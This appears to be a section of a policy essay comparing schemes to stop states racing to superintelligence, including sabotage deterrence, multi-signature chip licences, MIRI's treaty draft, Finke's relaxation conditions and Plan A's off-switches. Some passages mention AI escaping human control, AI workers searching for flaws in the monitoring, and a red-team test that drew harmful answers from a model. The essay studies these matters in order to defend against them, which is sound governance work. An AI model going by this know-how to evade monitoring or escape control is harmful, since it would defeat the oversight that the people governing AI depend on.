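Even without any authority above them, states might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that a state loses if its rival builds superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Each state therefore has a reason to sabotage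 any rival's bid for dominance, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to make one.

The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations between the leading powers. To keep MAIM stable, they want states to say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. Inspection would show Vesta where to strike, but under MAIM that vulnerability helps keep both sides from racing.

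Sabotage also avoids a weakness in the threat to restart. Nobody believes that threat if a race would be too deadly to start, but Norland can sabotage Vesta's project without building anything dangerous itself.

The main criticisms concern whether states would know when to attack, whether an attack would work, and whether anyone would dare to make one.

**When to attack.** AI usually advances in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies a war. Norland could advance a little at a time and dare Vesta to object. Vesta also has to notice the project in time, so MAIM does not get around premise 3. An existing halt would help, because any run far above 10²⁴ operations would cross a line that both had accepted. Under common limits, Vesta would have to tell an illegal project from the legal ones around it. After a full return, there would be no agreed line.

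Sabotage delays the target, but the delay is shorter when the target has more chips. By the earlier figures, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes Norland 9.5 months with 100,000 H100s, and destroying half of them before the run starts adds another 9.5 months. With 400,000 chips, the run takes 2.4 months, and destroying half adds only 2.4 months. Norland could also spread its chips among hidden or underground sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed for years.

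**Whether a state would dare to attack.** Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If Vesta bombed data centres in a nuclear-armed Norland, it would risk nuclear war to prevent a danger that its own experts might dispute, so Norland might reasonably doubt that Vesta would attack. A cyberattack is easier to threaten because it need not kill anyone, but Norland could repair much of the damage. Vesta might also have to act before it was certain of the danger, and so might attack over a false alarm.

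The threat could still be useful despite these objections. The mere possibility of an attack can deter a government, and even a short delay could give others time to respond. But the threat works best as a supplement to a halt when both sides can see violations. It would be least reliable after a full return of authority to states, when it might be the only restraint left.

### Chips that need several governments' permission

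Enforcement could also be built into the chips. Each chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only with a valid digital licence, which would expire after a set time. A licence would be valid only if several governments had signed it with secret keys. If one of them refused to sign a renewal, the chips would stop when the licence expired, without anyone having to attack them.

Britain and the United States used a similar arrangement for the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963. Launching a missile required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American officer. Neither government could use the missiles alone, and they needed no higher authority to enforce this.

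The length of the licence would limit how far a cheat could get. Suppose Vesta discovers a forbidden run in Norland and immediately refuses to sign new licences. If Norland's 400,000 chips have just received 30-day licences, they can still perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 40% of a decisive run. With one-week licences, they could perform about 10%. Shorter licences would therefore allow less cheating, but a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel would also shut down legitimate work sooner.

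The number of signatures required also matters. If Norland and Vesta must both sign, either can stop the other. If any three of five governments can sign, no single government can block the rest, but three allies could license themselves to race. Requiring all five signatures would prevent that, but it would also give each government a veto.

Such a veto would be dangerous if it covered every use of a chip, because Vesta could threaten to turn off the chips in Norland's hospitals during a trade dispute. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring joint permission only for the fast connections that large training runs need, and letting chips run existing models without it.

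The greatest difficulty is that each government would physically possess the chips the lock is meant to control. A state-funded laboratory could spend years trying to open the component or copy its keys, and nobody has shown that a chip can resist this. Both sides would also have to trust the design, since a hidden flaw could let one of them escape the lock or turn off the other's chips. Even a perfect lock would not control older chips or chips made in a secret factory. Norland and Vesta would still need inspectors to watch the factories, and a credible response if someone built chips without the lock.

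### Treaties that enforce themselves

No government can make another keep a treaty, so in a 1994 article on environmental agreements, the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties would survive anyway. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given how the others would respond.

A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. A country that holds back loses 1 but adds 0.3 to every country's payoff, including its own. Each country gets 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 if all ten hold back, and 0 if none does.

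Suppose that only four countries hold back. Each gets 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. If one leaves, the remaining three would each get 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 by holding back, so they stop too and everybody gets 0. No member gains by leaving. But if five hold back, each gets 0.5, and a country that leaves gets 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, because the other four still do better by continuing. So one leaves, and the treaty settles at four members, although all ten countries would be better off if everyone joined.

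Barrett concluded that when many countries have a lot to gain from cooperating, a self-enforcing treaty may achieve little of that gain. Two countries are in a better position, since either can make it unprofitable for the other to leave by ending its own cooperation in response. Norland and Vesta can each threaten to restart AI development if the other does.

A treaty can also change what countries gain by joining. Barrett's best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing access to most of the market, so the rest had a reason to join, and nearly every country eventually did. Norland and Vesta could similarly sell advanced chips only to countries that accept the limit. This would be a strong incentive for Brazil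 but a weak one for a country that can make its own chips.

Barrett has also studied cooperation to prevent a sudden catastrophe. If everyone knows the exact threshold for the catastrophe, and one country's failure to do its part is enough to cause it, no country gains by leaving prevention to the others. The problem becomes an assurance game. In experiments Barrett ran with Astrid Dannenberg, groups usually contributed enough to avoid a loss when they knew the threshold, but too little when it was uncertain.

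Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it escapes human control. If Norland trains a system at 3 × 10²⁴ operations and nothing goes wrong, its leaders may decide that the ceiling was too cautious, and Vesta may not think such a small violation justifies restarting the race. Common limits would let each country test higher levels legally, so an ordinary violation would be closer to a fatal one. If states regained full authority, neither country would break an agreement by going further, and each would have to decide for itself where the danger began.

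## Terms of return designed to prevent a new race

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it expensive for a country to stay outside the treaty. An AI agreement could also include terms that make a race less attractive or less feasible once the limits loosen or a member leaves. Existing proposals would disarm any state that leaves, set conditions for raising the limits, have rival countries advance together, or let rivals switch off each other's data centres. All of them would take away some of the freedom that returning authority is supposed to restore. They are also designed for agreements that states made themselves, so none covers how a company that had carried out a pivotal act should hand over its power.

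### Leaving without the chips

MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* in September 2025, two months before the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The November agreement lets the United States and China govern by unanimous consent. The September draft instead has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, which takes most decisions by majority. A great power could therefore lose a vote on its own conduct, which makes the draft fairer to other countries but harder for great powers to accept.

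The treaty in the September draft has no end date. *Article XV* lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, a formula common in arms treaties, but the state must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must also hand over its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the remaining members may still take "Protective Actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

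A state normally leaves a treaty to regain the freedom it gave up. A state that withdrew under these terms would lose its vote and its chips but remain under the ban. The article describes withdrawal as an exercise of "national sovereignty", but a state that followed it would shed few obligations besides its membership fees. Premise 1 of the argument against return, that states are free to advance, would therefore be false for that state.

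A government that wants to race is unlikely to follow the article. If Norland gives notice, it has to surrender the chips it needs, so it would do better to cheat in secret or to leave and keep them. But the article makes Norland's intentions easier to read. A state that leaves with its chips has plainly broken the treaty, and the draft presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so Vesta would not have to prove what Norland was planning.

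The year's notice also gives Vesta less time than it seems to. In the earlier example, a well-prepared country needs 4.4 months to train a decisive system. Norland could give notice, start training the same day and finish before the year was half over. That would be illegal, because the limits still bind a state that has given notice, but only inspectors and force could stop it. The article sets no schedule for removing chips within the year. The notice period would protect other countries much better if the largest clusters had to be removed in the first few weeks.

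Protective Actions are meant to counter premise 4, that nothing else deters states from advancing. They would be a serious threat to a country that depends on others for its chips, but a much weaker one to Norland or Vesta, because it is hard to credibly threaten a nuclear power with force. The terms for leaving therefore place the tightest constraints on the countries least able to race.

### How MIRI would end the halt

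Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They leave the exact conditions open but suggest four:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what its builders intend.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing dangerous AI or spreading it.
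- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

The global project matters most for preventing a race. If development resumed in one joint project and national programmes stayed under the old limits, Norland and Vesta would have no programmes to race with. They would share authority over advanced AI, but neither would get it back for itself. The project resembles the international owner that the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy, and states would give up a similar amount of control.

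Finke sees two problems with making such a project a condition. It would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and it could become powerful compared with any one of its members, so few governments would want to create it. If the condition also required a particular state to take part, that state could prolong the halt for everyone by refusing to join.

Scher and colleagues admit that the halt might not last as long as it needs to. Leaders may fear a secret project so much that they consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they believe premise 3, that others cannot catch a breakout in time, this fear can end a halt even if nobody is cheating.

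The agreement could have reduced this fear by destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspection and political will to make up for the shorter time to respond. States that later took over the halt would inherit both the chips and that shorter response time.

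### Conditions for raising the limit

Finke asks how the parties to an agreement should decide that its limits can rise. The past treaties in the study, on subjects from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, offer little help. They mostly set out how a single state may leave, and none specifies the conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

In the study, Finke grades seven kinds of relaxation condition on four qualities. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies have tried hard to meet it on paper. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state can still withdraw when its view of the danger changes, and it has precedent if earlier agreements used it successfully. Finke tentatively ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

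| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None is written into the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
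| Preparedness has improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties will specify the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the only condition Finke rates as highly accurate, but nobody has settled how to measure it. One option is for a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh the dangers differently from the council, and some would resent having to defer to it.

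A narrower test would be easier to judge but could mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. None got harmful answers in all ten test cases, though many succeeded in some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a treaty had required only that no tester succeed in every case, the parties would have raised the limit because of a result that did not hold up for a week of public testing.

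Counting incidents has a different flaw, because anyone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause more of them. One database attributed 211 of the 370 AI-related incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors. A low count during a halt would also reveal little about the more capable systems that would follow it.

Finke recommends a two-stage agreement because good conditions are so hard to write in advance. It follows the model of the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer before agreeing on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. For AI, the limits would apply at once, and the parties would work out how to relax them during the first stage.

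That stage would last five years. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to approve them. If they could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

### Why meeting the conditions would not rule out a race

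The relaxation conditions in Finke's study mostly measure whether AI has become safer, not whether states would race to build it. In Gan's model, safer AI makes a breakout more tempting. Norland and Vesta could therefore meet a condition on preparedness, raise the limit and still end up in a race, though probably a less deadly one.

Finke's idea that governments should publish how they would act once advanced AI exists comes closer to addressing the problem, but a government can easily change such a plan. A better condition would require inspectors to show, in realistic trials, that they would detect a breakout from the next ceiling in time for others to respond. This would address premise 3 directly, but it would be difficult to verify, and a state that wanted to keep the old limit could always call the trials unrealistic.

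The study also describes raising the ceiling gradually. If Norland and Vesta raise it tenfold and find that inspectors cannot keep up, they can stop there, which they could not easily do after a full return of authority. Small steps reduce what the two countries risk on any one decision, though they do not remove the temptation to cheat.

Deadlock is a more serious weakness. Under MIRI's terms, disagreement leaves the halt in place. Under Finke's, the agreement would presumably lapse if the parties agreed on neither conditions nor an extension. If Norland wanted a full return, it could reject every proposal until the five years ran out, and Vesta would have good reason to start preparing well before then. Finke mentions that the treaty could let a chosen group of members approve the conditions without the rest. That would stop a small country from blocking agreement, but a group without Norland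 or Vesta could hardly decide for them.

The parties could instead agree that the existing limit stays until they approve new terms. This would remove the reward for stalling, but it would also let either country hold the other to the old limit indefinitely. Finke's version protects sovereignty better but carries a greater risk of a race.

It also has little to deter a great power from breaking the limit. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's AI and would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Reputation matters more when countries expect to gain from trading with one another, and they may not expect that once some of them have advanced AI.

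### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke's notice period is a third as long as MIRI's because it is meant to protect the state that leaves. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously well behind its members, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre. Construction would take four to twelve months at the fastest rates cited earlier, and members need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead of that country.

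Suppose Norland gives notice on the day construction starts. Norland and the outsider each have 100,000 H100s, and a decisive run takes either of them 9.5 months. Norland's chips are installed and its staff are ready, so it can start its run as soon as its notice expires.

| Time the outsider needs to build | Norland gives 4 months' notice | Norland gives 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Both finish after 13.5 months | Norland finishes 8 months behind |
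| 12 months | Norland finishes 8 months ahead | Both finish after 21.5 months |

A year's notice is safe for Norland only if the outsider builds slowly. With four months' notice, Norland at least keeps up with even the fastest builder. Finke warns that the period would have to change if construction became faster. Four months is already fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

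Vesta, which stays in the treaty, has different interests. Norland might exaggerate the threat from the outsider because it wants to get ahead of Vesta. In four months, Norland could build another data centre and have it ready to start training on its first free day. Vesta could respond by giving notice too. If it did so a week after Norland, Norland would have only a week's head start, but the treaty would have given them both a date to start racing.

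Twelve months would give Vesta time to investigate Norland's reasons, negotiate, and see that inspectors removed Norland's chips. MIRI can propose such a long period because, under its plan, members would deny outsiders advanced chips and, if necessary, act against them, so a member should never have to leave in order to keep up. If that policy failed, a member that obeyed the withdrawal rules would have no chips at all when it faced a rising outsider.

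The two proposals therefore disagree mainly about whether members could hold outsiders back. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A treaty could combine both periods by requiring four months when inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to the limit and twelve otherwise. Norland and Vesta would then need to trust the inspectors' finding when each had a strong interest in disputing it.

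### Moving forward together

Plan A is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who had earlier described how an AI race could end in disaster. *AI 2040*, the announcement that accompanied it in July 2026, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and let AI advance under a shared ceiling. They pause development in 2035, when AI is at about the level of top human experts, then move on to superintelligence in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

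Plan A is closer to a return under common limits than to a long halt, because states have authority over AI for most of the scenario. Companies keep training and selling AI, but only in data centres that both founding governments can audit, and the two countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Other countries would follow the rules with hardly any vote on them, in exchange for access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. They would lose more sovereignty than the two founders.

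Plan A is meant to reduce the benefit of advancing, which premise 2 assumes. Everyone may use the AI systems that companies build and see the research behind them, so a country gains less by being first. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the goal is for several companies in several countries to advance slowly and safely together. Countries would also have less economic reason to hurry. Even in this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the scenario.

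Military advantage is harder to share. If Norland secretly trained a much better system, its lead would be worth more to it than its share of the common benefits. In Gan's model and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals also have less time to respond and less room for caution. Keeping several countries near the frontier stops any one from dominating the rest while the agreement works, but if the agreement failed, more countries could start a race.

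### Open research

Under Plan A, governments would decide what to ban by looking at all AI research and discussing whatever alarmed them. Outsiders could see training code and the designs of new systems, and run the same experiments as a company's staff, but the finished models would remain secret.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, supports the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*, published on Planned Obsolescence. When METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI, it had to justify in advance why each question was relevant, so it could ask about dangers it already suspected but had little room to discover others. Companies could then remove information from the report, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the full evidence. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's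 security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

Cotra argues that with open research, scientists could work out much faster which practices are dangerous, and anyone could see whether a company was following the rules. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at spotting violations, because they have the knowledge and a motive to complain. This would ease the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants' worry that inspectors would fall behind the technology.

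She also thinks it is a great deal to ask, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors, which would make it harder to know whether an AI system is trustworthy.

Open research does not reveal secret data centres, and it gives the people running them better methods. It would also be difficult to undo. If states later took back full authority over AI, they could close their laboratories again, but everybody would keep what they had learned.

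### Whether Plan A's deal is meant to last

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. He notes that the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons eventually expired, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 writes that the plan's writers share this view and expect a complete and permanent pause to collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race would resume, possibly when relations between countries were even worse.

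Secret projects are another reason to hurry. The authors estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain. Alexander adds that chips and algorithms will keep improving until modest equipment can train dangerous AI, and inspectors would then have far too many places to check.

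MIRI and Plan A thus share the concern that the limits will fail. MIRI would still keep the halt for as long as safety requires, because it considers alignment too hard to solve on a schedule. Plan A treats the agreement as temporary and aims to finish the dangerous work before it ends. Alexander says the dates would change if the evidence called for it, so 2040 is not a firm deadline.

The scenario is weak evidence that any of this is politically possible. As Alexander explains, it assumes that the United States makes only good choices, although it is meant to show other countries behaving believably. China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. That tie also gives a later American president a reason to regret the deal.

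### What would prevent a race in 2040

The hope in Plan A is that AI systems as capable as the best human researchers will have solved alignment by the time the pause ends. Once people are very confident that these systems are trustworthy, governments would give them final control over certain dangerous powers. In Alexander's account, presidents and other leaders would still make everyday decisions, but if one of them tried to launch nuclear weapons for no good reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. The AI systems would then decide how quickly it was safe to develop superintelligence, even if that took until 2100.

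Plan A would therefore prevent a race at the restart by making premise 1 false, since states would already have given up the power to break the agreement. No other proposal here asks them to give up so much, and it is hard to see how they could take that power back from AI systems meant to resist reckless governments.

The method works only if those systems would put the agreement above their own governments' orders. A system completely loyal to Norland's government might help Norland to race. Alexander expects countries to choose different values for their AI, or to let companies and individuals choose, and he leaves the question of how far AI should obey governments for later debate.

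The chips that Plan A allows could make a collapse much more dangerous long before 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* starts from the scenario's own assumptions that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

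A cheat could also use banned algorithms. Companies in Plan A may study new algorithms but have to publish them, and the joint regulator then bans the dangerous ones. A government that left the deal could immediately start using all the banned ones. As in the example of Norland and Vesta, each side might begin early because it feared the other was about to.

The extra chips in Plan A are meant to make a secret project matter less, although they would also make an open breakout faster. If the recorded stock grows a hundredfold while the hidden stock stays the same, the missing share falls from 1.5% to about 0.015% of the total. The added compute is also meant to improve AI through methods that people understand, instead of new algorithms whose reasoning they might not be able to follow.

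Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, with a ban on new chips and slow improvement in algorithms. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable existing data centres. The main drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that AI whose reasoning is hard to read may be more dangerous. If an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race after a collapse could hardly be worse, but if the ordinary risk was 10%, the stored chips might raise it a great deal.

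### Off-switches in a rival's hands

An international body can find a violation and still be unable to act, as the IAEA was in North Korea. One answer is to let the body write the rules and check compliance while each state holds an off-switch for its rival's AI. Plan A contains a drastic version called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

Forethought describes an arrangement in which nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country found the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres.

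This proposal targets premise 4. It goes further than licences that several governments must sign, because the data centres would remain open to attack even if someone disabled the lock in the chips. An attack in Mongolia might also be less likely to start a wider war, because it would not hit American soil. Attacking would not require a vote, so neither country could protect itself with a veto. But each would have to leave much of its economy open to attack by its rival, which few governments would accept unless they were very afraid of superintelligence.

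The first obstacle Forethought raises is speed. If an intelligence explosion takes less than a day, a week-long licence expires far too late. Inspectors would have only hours to notice the violation, convince their government and get the data centres destroyed. Meanwhile, the violator could copy its new system to another site, send troops to defend its data centres, or use millions of AI workers to look for flaws in the monitoring.

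More than two powers would complicate the arrangement. Suppose Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop Europe alone. It would have to rely on China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and China and Europe might cheat together.

Forethought worries most about whether a government would use the switch. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage China from punishing a US violation, since the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

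Punishing the United States could leave China further behind. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also stores some older chips out of its rival's reach, in roughly the pre-deal proportions of 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would choose this only if its leaders feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than an American victory, and ten or fifteen years into an agreement, they might no longer feel that way.

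Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before anyone could intervene.

A switch that cut only the fast connections between chips, like the narrower licences described earlier, would be easier to use, because a government could act on a suspicion and restore the connections if the suspicion proved wrong. The government would have to act before the cheat found a way round the lock, so even this switch would work much better if the agreement had also limited the stock of chips.

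The table shows how each design deals with the four premises and its drawbacks for states. Plan A's off-switches have their own row because governments could adopt them without the rest of the plan.

| Design | 1. States are free to advance | 2. Advancing pays | 3. Others cannot catch a breakout in time | 4. Nothing else deters | Cost to sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's drafts | Denied: a state that leaves gives up its chips, and a joint project replaces national ones | Mostly left alone | Monitoring and a year's notice help, but the chips remain | Sanctions and force, which are weak against great powers | High, because leaving does not end the ban |
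| Finke's two stages | Accepted if the agreement lapses or a state leaves | Safer AI may make it more tempting | Gradual increases limit the risk of each step | Mainly reputation | Low, because a state can leave in four months |
| Plan A | Limited by a shared ceiling, then by AI systems with final control | Reduced by sharing research and benefits | Audits cover most chips, but growing compute makes a breakout faster | Relies on the off-switches | High, and extreme after the handover in 2040 |
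| Off-switches held by rivals | Advancing requires a rival's continuing permission | Reduced only if the rival would use the switch | Detection may have to take hours | Strong in theory, but using the switch would be ruinous | High, because a rival could shut down much of the economy |
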